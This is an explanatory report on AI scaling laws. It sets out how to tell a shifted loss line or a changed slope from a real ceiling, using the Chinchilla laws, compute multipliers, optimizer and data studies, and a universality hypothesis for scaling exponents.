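# Have AI scaling laws been "broken"? Telling a shifted line or a changed slope from a real ceiling

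## What a scaling law says, and what "broken" can mean

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a machine-learning model's error to the resources used to train it. This report covers the laws for large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. As the resources grow, the model's error in predicting text falls, following a nearly straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made these laws central to the field. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, working mostly at OpenAI, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found smooth trends over more than six orders of magnitude.

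Developers have since used such formulas to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Commentators have announced several times that the laws had broken, but "broken" can refer to at least six different events, some of which leave the law unchanged.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, it repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called the optimizer slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, billions in a modern model) so that the actual next tokens get higher probabilities.

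Loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the model reads the first three words, its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The overall loss is the average across every token in the test text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero, so lower is better.

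The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.0 means a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats perplexity and cross-entropy as equivalent measures and describes pretraining as training a compressor, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Both measures depend on the test text and how it is divided into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their formulas therefore have no fundamental meaning. Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and any difference in tokenization is accounted for.

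Scale has three measures: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and compute C, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

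### One line on logarithmic axes

In its simplest modern form the law has one variable:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss. E is the floor, or irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited scale because even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will choose next. The rest is reducible loss, which scale can remove. The factor A sets the size of the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as scale increases.

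Subtract E from both sides and take logarithms:

log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −α and intercept log A. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis stand for equal ratios, so each tenfold increase in compute is a step of the same length to the right and multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, 10^(−α). The intercept is the line's height at C = 1. Its value means little by itself because it depends on the unit of compute, but a change in it matters.

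The straight line describes the reducible loss, which is the total loss minus a constant floor. The 2020 formulas had no floor. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts that several later studies added one because it fitted the data better. Including a floor changes the exponent a good deal. Without one, Kaplan and colleagues got a slope of 0.050 for compute, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists values of 0.048 and 0.052 for total loss in its survey of exponents. Fits with a floor give slopes around 0.15 for the reducible loss. The two kinds of exponent measure different things, and anyone who compares them directly will see a change of slope that never took place.

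The exponent is small in both cases. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11% at α = 0.05 and about 32% at α = 1/6. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute at α = 0.05 and 64 times at α = 1/6.

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He emphasizes that on the 2020 compute chart, the loss falls only from 6 to 3 while compute rises by a factor of a million. The chart's axes are chosen so that the line runs from corner to corner, which hides how shallow it is. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly 70 times the compute of the model before. A 70-fold increase removes 19% of the reducible loss at a slope of 0.05, and about half of it at a slope of 1/6.

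Both adjectives seem right, but the first has no bearing on whether a law has broken, because the formula itself predicts steep diminishing returns. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a one-line post, sensibly proposes that because returns have always diminished, the phrase "diminishing returns" should be kept for results worse than the known power law predicts.

Companies care about scaling laws because they can use them to predict how a large model will perform before they train it. Before OpenAI finished GPT-4, its researchers fitted a power law plus a constant to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal body of code. Much smaller projects do the same. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which studies networks whose units communicate in pulses, extended its fitted line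 tenfold beyond the data. The line predicted a loss of 2.74, and the actual loss was 2.76. A loss slightly higher than predicted, as in this case, is normal when a scaling law holds and isn't evidence that it has broken.

No theorem guarantees, however, that the trend will hold over the next tenfold increase in scale. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation at the top of their range but noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, cautions that a scaling law may summarize behaviour without fully explaining what causes it. A fitted line can therefore fail outside the range of the data used to fit it.

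### Model size, data and the compute-optimal frontier

Compute can go into a bigger model or into more text. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, regards the split between the two as the core of the subject, and the one-variable formula hides it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the study that produced Chinchilla, brought it into the open with a law in two variables:

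L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here A and α apply only to model size, and B and β only to data, so they are not the constants in the compute law above. E is again the loss of an ideal predictor. The N term is the loss added because a model of finite size falls short of that ideal even after perfect training. The D term is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text.

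Because the loss is a sum, if N grows without limit while D stays fixed, the loss approaches E + B/D^β, which is above the true floor, E. Kaplan and colleagues had seen the same pattern with a different formula. Performance improves predictably when model size and data grow together, but returns diminish when either is held fixed.

For any compute budget, some split between N and D gives the lowest loss. The compute-optimal frontier is the set of those lowest losses, one for each budget. One way Hoffmann and colleagues located it was to fix nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and train models of many sizes at each, using more tokens for the smaller models. Plotted against model size, the losses at each budget formed a U-shaped curve whose lowest point is on the frontier.

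Algebra gives the same thing from the formula. Minimize L while holding 6ND equal to C, and the best split satisfies

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At that point, a one per cent increase in model size reduces loss by as much as a one per cent increase in data. Substituting the solution into the law shows that both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the frontier is a one-variable law of the kind described earlier, with slope αβ/(α+β). The Chinchilla fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, according to *Predict before you train* (2026), which applies the same formula to particle physics. Those values imply a slope of about 0.15, which means that each tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by about 30%. If both exponents were one third, the slope would be exactly 1/6.

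A training run tests the frontier law only if it lies on the frontier. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute budget with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Someone who plotted only Gopher would have seen a disappointing return on compute because too much of it went to parameters and too little to data.

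### Six meanings of "broken"

Suppose, as an invented example, that the floor is 1.70, the slope is 1/6, and the latest run on the frontier reached a total loss of 2.00, so the reducible loss is 0.30. If the law holds, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.68, and the total falls to 1.90. Total loss therefore improves by only 5% even when the law holds. The table gives the result of the same tenfold increase in compute for each of the other cases.

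| What has happened | Reducible loss after the tenfold | Total loss | With more compute after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the law holds | 0.204 | 1.90 | 32% off the reducible loss per tenfold |
| Shift: a new recipe lowers A by 10% | 0.184 | 1.88 | 32% per tenfold, as before |
| Changed slope: α drops to 0.10 | 0.238 | 1.94 | 21% per tenfold |
| Approach to the floor: the start is 1.73, not 2.00 | 0.020 | 1.72 | 32% per tenfold of very little |
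| Faulty experiment | appears higher than 0.204 | appears higher than 1.90 | a sound rerun gives 1.90 |
| Scarce input: no additional data | 0.220 | 1.92 | total loss never gets below 1.85 |
| Ceiling | 0.300 | 2.00 | no gain |

A shift is a change in A. A change in the recipe, meaning everything about training other than scale, raises or lowers the reducible loss by the same factor at every compute budget, so the new line runs parallel to the old one. Engineers often express the distance between the lines as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old recipe needs to match the new one. A shift can also be for the worse. If a company switches to worse text, its line moves up, but each further tenfold increase in compute still cuts the reducible loss by the same factor as before.

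With a changed slope, the return to scale differs. The point where the slope changes is a break in the strict sense, and the shortfall (or the gain, if the line steepens) compounds with each further tenfold increase in scale. One new run can hardly distinguish a changed slope from a shifted line. In the example, a reducible loss of 0.238 could come from a drop in α to 0.10 or from an upward shift of about 17%. The two produce different losses only after another tenfold increase, when the weaker slope gives 0.189 and the shifted line gives 0.162.

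Near the floor, the law can hold exactly even as a plot of total loss goes flat. Starting from a loss of 1.73, the next tenfold increase in scale still removes 32% of the reducible loss, but that is only 0.01, about half a per cent of the total. The flat curve looks just as it would if scaling had stopped working, although a plot of reducible loss would still show a straight line. Making that second plot requires knowing where the floor is.

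An apparent break can also come from a flaw in the experiment. The learning rate may not suit the length of the run, or the split between N and D may be poor, so the measured loss is higher than the recipe could have reached. The fault may also be in the small runs used to fit the line, so that a good large run seems to miss it. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed published scaling laws and found that the choice of equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change the resulting law. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of their disagreement with the 2020 study to a learning-rate schedule that did not match the number of training tokens. If a fault of this kind caused the anomaly, correcting it should make the anomaly disappear.

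The two-variable law shows the effect of a scarce input. The row in the table assumes exponents of one third for both size and data, and each contributes 0.15 to the reducible loss at the start. If the developer has no more text and puts the whole tenfold increase into a larger model, the size term shrinks to 0.07 and the data term stays the same. The loss is then 1.92 instead of 1.90, a barely noticeable difference. After another tenfold increase it is 1.88 instead of 1.84, and from there the curve flattens toward 1.85. This looks like a weakening slope at first and a floor later, but new text would undo the flattening.

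A ceiling is a point beyond which more scale brings no further gain on the measure in question. This is what most people have in mind when they hear that scaling is over. If loss stopped improving well above the floor, even with sound experiments and enough of every input, that would be a true failure of the law. A ceiling on test scores can be trivial, because no score can exceed 100%.

Researchers also use the word in the opposite sense, as in breaking a record. A team "breaks" or "beats" a scaling law when its new method reaches a lower loss than the old line predicts for the same compute. Usually the line has shifted down, and sometimes its slope has become steeper. Ord reports estimates from the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and he points out that this lowers the constant without improving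 the exponent. So "they broke the scaling law" can mean that results were worse than the law predicted or that they were better, and headlines rarely make clear which.

Downward shifts cause similar confusion. A better recipe moves the line down on a loss chart, but on a chart of test scores, where higher is better, a downward shift is a setback. Neither shift changes the slope. A steeper line is an improvement on both charts, because the loss falls faster or the score rises faster.

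### The law, the compute and the value

A scaling law that still holds does not ensure progress. In a discussion of whether pretraining had stalled, Ord separated three claims that people often conflate: that the scaling law holds, that the compute used in frontier training runs is growing as fast as it did, and that each tenfold increase in compute is still worth having. He was willing to grant the first, and said he would not be surprised if the curve had no kink, but he doubted the other two. He thought that yearly growth in training compute for frontier models had slowed from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He also thought that the practical return on a tenfold increase had dropped, possibly because developers had already used all the books and had only lower-quality text to add.

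The pace of compute growth matters because many charts have dates on the horizontal axis. At a slope of 1/6, a developer that multiplies its compute by ten every year cuts its reducible loss by 32% a year. If growth slows to threefold, the yearly cut falls to 17%. The curve then bends sharply when plotted by date, even though it is still straight when plotted against compute.

A curve that bends the other way, toward faster improvement, can also mislead. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Faster growth in compute, better training recipes or a steeper slope could produce that change. A plot of loss against date cannot distinguish these causes, which is presumably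 why Raschka, who welcomed the data, asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

Pretraining loss doesn't fully measure a model's value to customers. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model can therefore become far more useful while its pretraining loss stays the same.

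A small exponent doesn't determine whether further scaling is worth the money. Ord himself allows that income might rise much faster than loss falls, so a company could rationally pay ten times as much for an 11% cut in loss. A company could also decide that the next tenfold increase isn't worth the electricity and stop, even though all its results still fit the scaling law.

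## A shifted line: the same slope with a different constant

A shift changes only the constant A in L = E + A·C^(−α). The old and new lines are parallel, so the horizontal distance between them is the same everywhere. That distance gives the compute multiplier, which you can calculate from the old and new values of A.

Suppose the new recipe reaches some loss with compute C, and the old recipe needs m times as much. At that point the two reducible losses are equal:

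A_old·(mC)^(−α) = A_new·C^(−α)

C cancels, which leaves

m = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α)

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) defines the multiplier the same way, as the ratio of the compute that two fitted laws require for the same loss. For a pure shift, this ratio is the same at every loss.

Scaling lines are shallow, so a small drop in the line is equivalent to a large change in compute. If a new recipe lowers A by 10%, the ratio A_old/A_new is 1.11. At α = 1/6, the compute multiplier is 1.11 to the sixth power, or 1.9. At α = 0.05, it is 1.11 to the twentieth power, or 8.2. For a given α, the multiplier is the same for a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP as for one of 10²⁵.

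The two figures describe different improvements. The slope of 0.05 comes from fits without a floor, in which A sets the height of the total loss. In the invented example with a floor of 1.70 and a total loss of 2.00, a 10% cut in the reducible loss lowers the total by only 0.03, or 1.5%. A 10% cut in the total loss would be a much larger improvement. Combining the constant from one kind of fit with the exponent from the other therefore gives a meaningless multiplier.

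A setback shifts the line up without changing its slope. If the developer loses the 10% improvement, every run, whatever its size, needs 1.9 times as much compute to reach the same loss as before (at α = 1/6). In the example, the reducible loss starts at 0.33 instead of 0.30, and a tenfold increase in compute lowers it to 0.23 instead of 0.20. A developer whose compute triples every year makes up for the setback in about seven months.

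### Early evidence from speech, text and translation

The observation that better recipes shift the line without changing its slope predates the 2020 scaling laws. In the 2017 Baidu study *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models on successively larger pieces of a dataset and plotted error against the amount of data. For word prediction, they compared two kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time. One was the LSTM, then the standard design, and the other was the recurrent highway network, which has a quite different internal structure. Both had a slope of about 0.066, to within 1%. Going from two layers to four made the LSTM about 1.5% less accurate but didn't change the relative gain from more data. Two very different speech recognition systems also shared a slope, of about 0.30.

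Hestness and colleagues compared optimizers on models that predict text letter by letter, which is the closest of their comparisons to a modern change of recipe. Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, gave a curve about 5% lower than plain stochastic gradient descent, with nearly the same slope (0.095 and 0.094). If the multiplier formula is applied to data instead of compute, that 5% is equivalent to about 1.7 times as much data. They wrote that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent".

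Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, looked for such factors in machine translation, using up to 512 million English-German sentence pairs. They compared two forms of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with a hybrid that used an LSTM to produce its output. A single slope of 0.285 fitted all three. They derived the same multiplier formula for data and concluded from it that a slightly worse architecture needs more data by a fixed factor to reach the same loss, however low that loss is.

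The same held for text quality. Bansal and colleagues took a large set of sentence pairs scraped from the web and made two filtered versions, each using a different filter to remove bad pairs. One slope fitted the filtered and unfiltered sets. From their fitted constants, a model limited by data needs about 1.8 times as many unfiltered pairs to match its performance on the better filtered set.

When they corrupted clean sentences, the slope hardly changed, but the loss the model approached with unlimited data went up. The multiplier formula assumes that this limit is the same for both recipes. If the old recipe's limit is higher, then past some point no amount of data will let it match the new one. The slope did change, from about 0.28 to about 0.19, when the source sentences had been produced by another model translating backwards from German.

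### Training past the optimum

Developers often train a small model on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, because a small model is cheaper to run. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested how this affects the scaling law. They trained 104 models on three datasets and grouped them by M, the number of training tokens per parameter. An M of about 20 was compute-optimal in their setting, and they tested values up to 640. For each M, the reducible loss fell along a straight line as compute grew, and the lines were parallel.

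The two-variable law predicts this. Since D = M·N and C = 6ND, model size is N = √(C/6M) and data is D = √(CM/6). If the exponents for size and data are both α, substituting these gives

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η), with η = α/2

where a and b are fixed numbers. M appears only inside the bracket, which takes the place of the constant A, so changing the ratio of tokens to parameters moves the line but can't tilt it. Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula using 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of small runs. It accurately predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that took 300 times as much compute.

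The formula also gives the extra compute that overtraining requires. With η = 1/6, going from 20 tokens per parameter to 640 raises the constant by 17%, so reaching the same loss takes 2.6 times as much compute. At 100 times the optimal ratio, it takes about 5 times as much.

A shifted line can easily pass for a weaker slope. Suppose a developer's next model uses ten times the compute and also moves from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. In the example where the first model's reducible loss is 0.30, the next model's is 0.239. If the developer had stayed at 20 tokens per parameter and the slope had dropped to 0.10, it would have been 0.238. The two models lie on different parallel lines, so a line drawn through both doesn't have the slope that the parallel lines share.

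### Newer architectures and optimizers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the changes developers have made to the Transformer since its introduction in 2017. They compared a modern version with a "retro" one in which they had undone the changes to the activation function, normalization, word-order encoding and learning-rate schedule. The two versions had nearly identical slopes against compute. Most of the individual changes were worth less than a factor of two.

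In the formula, independent shifts multiply, but real ones seem to overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured separate gains between an LSTM and the modern Transformer that multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain they measured was a factor of 7.9. All their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the parallel lines cover only a small part of the range that matters to a large developer.

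Evidence at larger sizes comes from comparing optimizers, mostly with AdamW, a variant of Adam that has been the default for years. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute as three newer optimizers, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, to reach the same loss. This ratio held from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but only when the experimenters adjusted the training settings properly for each size. At α = 1/6, a 1.4-fold saving in compute corresponds to a 5% to 6% cut in the reducible loss. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the slopes for different optimizers differed modestly for small models and were nearly the same for larger ones, at 0.029 to 0.030.

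Fitting each optimizer separately can suggest that the slope changes too. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, made more than 250 training runs with five optimizers and first fitted the full two-variable law to each optimizer separately. The slope for model size was 0.49 for AdamW and 0.34 for a newer optimizer called Scion. This large difference may not be real. The fitted floors also differed, from 1.80 to 2.11, although the floor should depend on the text and not on the optimizer, and the constant A for AdamW was 4,966, give or take 4,612. Over a narrow range of model sizes, a larger A and a steeper slope nearly cancel, so many combinations fit the same points about equally well.

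Volkova and colleagues then used AdamW's exponents and floor for all five optimizers and gave each of the others two factors, one rescaling model size and one rescaling data. Nearly all the difference between optimizers was in the data factor. Training with Muon, for instance, was like having 2.1 times the tokens in one family of models and 1.4 times in another. When they fitted only models with fewer than a billion parameters and predicted the loss at 1.5 billion, the shared-slope law had less than half the error of the separate fits. This is good evidence for shifts but not proof, because a law with fewer adjustable numbers often extrapolates better even when it ignores a small difference in slope.

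A multiplier also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or running time. SOAP's data factor was 2.6, but each of its steps takes longer. When Volkova and colleagues used running time on their machines instead of tokens, the factor was only 1.4.

Some evidence points to a change in slope instead. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports slopes of 0.12 and 0.31 for two optimizers in a simplified model that theorists use, but leaves open whether the difference carries over to large language models. Chen and colleagues report some architectural changes whose multiplier grows with compute, but they too say that improvements to the constant are more common.

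### Liu and Gore's case for fixed exponents

If so many changes leave the slope alone, something more general than the recipe may be fixing it. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper from MIT published in June, propose what that is. They borrow the term "universality" from physics, where quite different materials can share exactly the same exponents. On their hypothesis, current language models form one such class, and data and architecture affect only the constants. Their formula splits the loss into an irreducible part and three others:

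L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rate over all steps. The width m is the number of values the model uses to represent each token, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the floor. Each exponent has its own mechanism, described in three earlier papers by the two of them and their collaborators.

A simplified calculation shows where the exponent of 1/3 for training time τ comes from. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. To put nearly all the probability on one token, the model must raise that token's score far above the rest. Suppose the model already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to enlarge the scale of its scores, β. The remaining loss comes from cases where two scores, before scaling, differ by less than about 1/β, so it shrinks in proportion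 to 1/β. The gradient, which determines how fast β grows, then shrinks as 1/β². As a result, β grows as the cube root of τ, and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

None of these steps depends on how often particular words occur. This part of the hypothesis comes from *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), which limits the result to an intermediate stage of training, after the predictions have become sharply peaked. Runs with too low a learning rate did not reach that stage. A follow-up, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), found that the softmax functions that determine which earlier words the model attends to can also add one-third terms.

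A model of width m represents each concept as a direction in a space with m dimensions. It represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions can't all be perpendicular and the concepts interfere with one another. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m. If the loss from this interference is proportional to the squared overlap, it falls with width with an exponent of 1, so doubling the width halves it.

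*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which introduced the argument, derives a different, data-dependent exponent for cases in which poorly represented concepts dominate the loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the exponent measured in openly available models was 0.91 ± 0.04 and that the supporting measurements concern the model's output layer. Those measurements don't establish what causes the scaling in the rest of the network.

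*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that loss in language models falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers, and concluded that averaging is the likely cause. Most layers make small, similar adjustments to the representation they receive. If their errors are independent, stacking the layers works like averaging repeated measurements, and the squared error falls as 1/ℓ. If each layer instead carried out one step of a smooth calculation, the loss would fall much faster, as 1/ℓ³.

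The slope for compute follows from these three. A Transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a given number of parameters, the loss is lowest when width and depth grow in proportion, so each grows as N^(1/3), and the width and depth terms of the loss together fall as N^(−1/3). In ordinary pretraining every step uses new text, so training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, and the training-time term falls as D^(−1/3). Because both exponents are one third, the compute-optimal frontier has a slope of 1/6. On the frontier, unfinished training accounts for half the reducible loss, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth.

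### How well the fits support it

Liu and Gore tested the formula on three families of models. Pythia is a set of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The Chinchilla data are 245 losses that other researchers reconstructed from DeepMind's experiments, and the Farseer data are 404 losses from a more recent scaling study. The main fits held the exponents at their theoretical values and adjusted only the constants. The more informative check is what happened when Liu and Gore let the exponents vary:

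| Quantity | Predicted exponent | Exponent when left free |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 1/3 | 0.31 to 0.37 (Pythia) |
| Tokens | 1/3 | 0.34 ± 0.01 (Chinchilla); 0.349 ± 0.009 (Farseer) |
| Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 (Chinchilla) |
| Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 (Chinchilla) |
| Parameters | 1/3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 (Farseer) |

They call these results "broadly consistent" with the theory, which seems fair for time and tokens but a little generous for the rest. The width exponent is two standard errors below 1, the Farseer exponent for parameters is about three standard errors below 1/3, and the depth exponent is too uncertain to be strong evidence. The compute slope barely changes, since the two free Farseer exponents together imply 0.161 instead of 0.167. With the slope fixed at 1/6, the predicted line fits the best losses at each budget very closely in both the Chinchilla and the Farseer data. But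 these fits have only 7 and 18 points, and a slightly different slope might fit equally well.

Liu and Gore say the hypothesis needs more verification and that Pythia covers too few model sizes to settle the width and depth terms. The formula applies only to large, well-trained models, so they left out the 10 Chinchilla points with the least data and the 80 Farseer points with the highest loss. They also can't yet explain why the constants differ between model families. The implied optimal number of tokens per parameter is 21 for Farseer, 36 for Chinchilla and 60 ± 38 for Pythia.

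Liu and Gore add the terms together and treat interactions between them as minor corrections, which may also be a weakness. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several laws to the lower-compute Farseer runs and predicted 112 higher-compute ones. A law in which model size and data interact had an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the error of Chinchilla's additive law. The additive law did worst near the compute-optimal ratio, where accuracy matters most for deriving the frontier.

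### The rival view: slopes inherited from data

Most theorists have looked for the source of the slope in the data. Some facts and skills come up constantly in text and most come up rarely, and their frequencies follow a power law. A model that learns the common ones first will improve quickly and then ever more slowly, with the frequencies determining the exponent of the loss. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), by Marcus Hutter, shows this in a very simple model. If the frequencies have exponent α, the error falls with exponent α/(1+α) as data grows. Hutter calls this "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning but thinks it captures a true cause of the scaling laws.

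In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), the scaling exponents generally depend on both the dataset and the architecture. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) relates them to the geometry of the data and reports that, for images, switching datasets or adding noise changes the slope considerably.

The translation experiments give mixed evidence on whether the data sets the slope. Bansal and colleagues found nearly the same slope in two collections of text from different sources, and noise barely changed it, which favours fixed exponents. But back-translated text lowered the slope by a third, as expected if the slope depends on the data. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different stages of training. The statistics of language predict a slope of 0.14 to 0.19 for data, which matches early training, while later training follows a slope closer to 1/3.

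The disagreement affects how to interpret a disappointing model. If the exponents are fixed, a change in the training text can raise the line but can't make it shallower, and the developer can compensate by multiplying compute by a constant factor. If the slope depends on the data, a different mix of text could make every later increase in scale improve the model less.

### What a multiplier at one budget leaves open

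Data has probably contributed more to recent gains than model recipes have, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a representative open model recipe and public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text ranged from about nine billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit to a much larger web scrape filtered by a trained classifier. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave the same gain as multiplying compute by 12.0, and the newer recipes gave the same gain as multiplying it by 3.7.

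The two kinds of gain were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the Epoch AI estimate of about threefold. Patel and Han could not compare losses fairly, because a model tends to do better on text that resembles its own training data, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Their multipliers therefore can't be converted into a change in A.

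Nor can a single multiplier show whether a line has shifted or tilted. A shift in loss gives one multiplier for all budgets. If the slopes differ, the multiplier depends on the compute C that the new recipe uses:

m(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α_old) · C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

One measured value of m isn't enough to separate a change in the constant from a change in the slope, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain from an algorithm as a function of compute, and the usual multiplier as the value of that function at one level of compute.

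Even a small change in slope can greatly change the gain at much larger amounts of compute. Suppose that a 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP had been measured in loss. If it came from a pure shift, it would still be 12-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the new slope were 5% steeper than the old one, the gain would grow to 24-fold, and if it were 5% shallower, the gain would shrink to 6-fold. Patel and Han suspect that better data helps large models less. They argue that small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large model may do better with a bigger collection of lower average quality than with repeated passes over a carefully filtered one. They also think that the factor of 3.7 understates the work on models, much of which went into making very large training runs possible.

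## A changed slope: when the return to scale itself differs

A changed slope shows up as a compute multiplier that grows with scale if the new slope is steeper and shrinks if it is shallower.

Suppose two recipes reach the same loss at a budget C₀, with slopes of 0.05 and 0.06. When the steeper recipe uses k times that budget, the earlier formula for unequal slopes gives a multiplier of

m = k^(0.06/0.05 − 1) = k^0.2

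| Compute spent on each recipe | Reducible loss of the steeper recipe, compared with the other | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| C₀/1,000 | 7% higher | 0.25 |
| C₀ | equal | 1 |
| 1,000 × C₀ | 7% lower | 4 |
| 1,000,000 × C₀ | 13% lower | 16 |

The losses stay close together even where the multiplier is large, so a small difference in slope is hard to measure. The first row shows that the steeper recipe is worse below C₀, so a developer who tests only small models would reject it.

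Studies also index the multiplier by different budgets. The table uses the steeper recipe's budget. If it used the other recipe's budget, the multiplier at 1,000 × C₀ would be 3.2 instead of 4.

### A power law with breaks

A slope can also change partway along a single recipe's line. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a general formula for such lines, based on curves that astrophysicists use. With one break it is

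y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁)

and every additional break adds another factor like the last one. Here y is a measure of performance, such as loss or error rate, and x is the resource that grows. The constant a is the limit that y approaches with unlimited scale, like the floor E. The offset b sets the height of the line, like A, and c₀ is the slope before the first break. With no breaks, only the ordinary law y = a + b·x^(−c₀) remains.

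Of the other three constants, d₁ sets the break's position on the horizontal axis, c₁ sets its size, and f₁ sets its sharpness, with smaller values of f₁ giving a sharper corner. When x is far below d₁, the factor is close to 1 and the slope stays at c₀. When x is far above d₁, the factor approaches (x/d₁)^(−c₁) and the slope becomes c₀ + c₁. A positive c₁ therefore steepens the line, and a negative c₁ flattens it.

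After a break to a smaller slope, more compute still lowers the loss. If the slope drops from 1/6 to 0.10, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,000 times the compute instead of 64 times, but the loss still approaches the same floor.

Scaling hits a ceiling only when the slope is zero. This happens when c₁ = −c₀, and the loss then levels off at about a + b·d₁^(−c₀), above the floor a. If c₁ is more negative still, more scale makes the model worse. Caballero and colleagues wanted their formula to cover this case because of double descent, in which error rises for a while as scale increases and then falls again. In practice, a very small slope is as bad as a ceiling, because at a slope of 0.01, halving the reducible loss would take about 10³⁰ times the compute.

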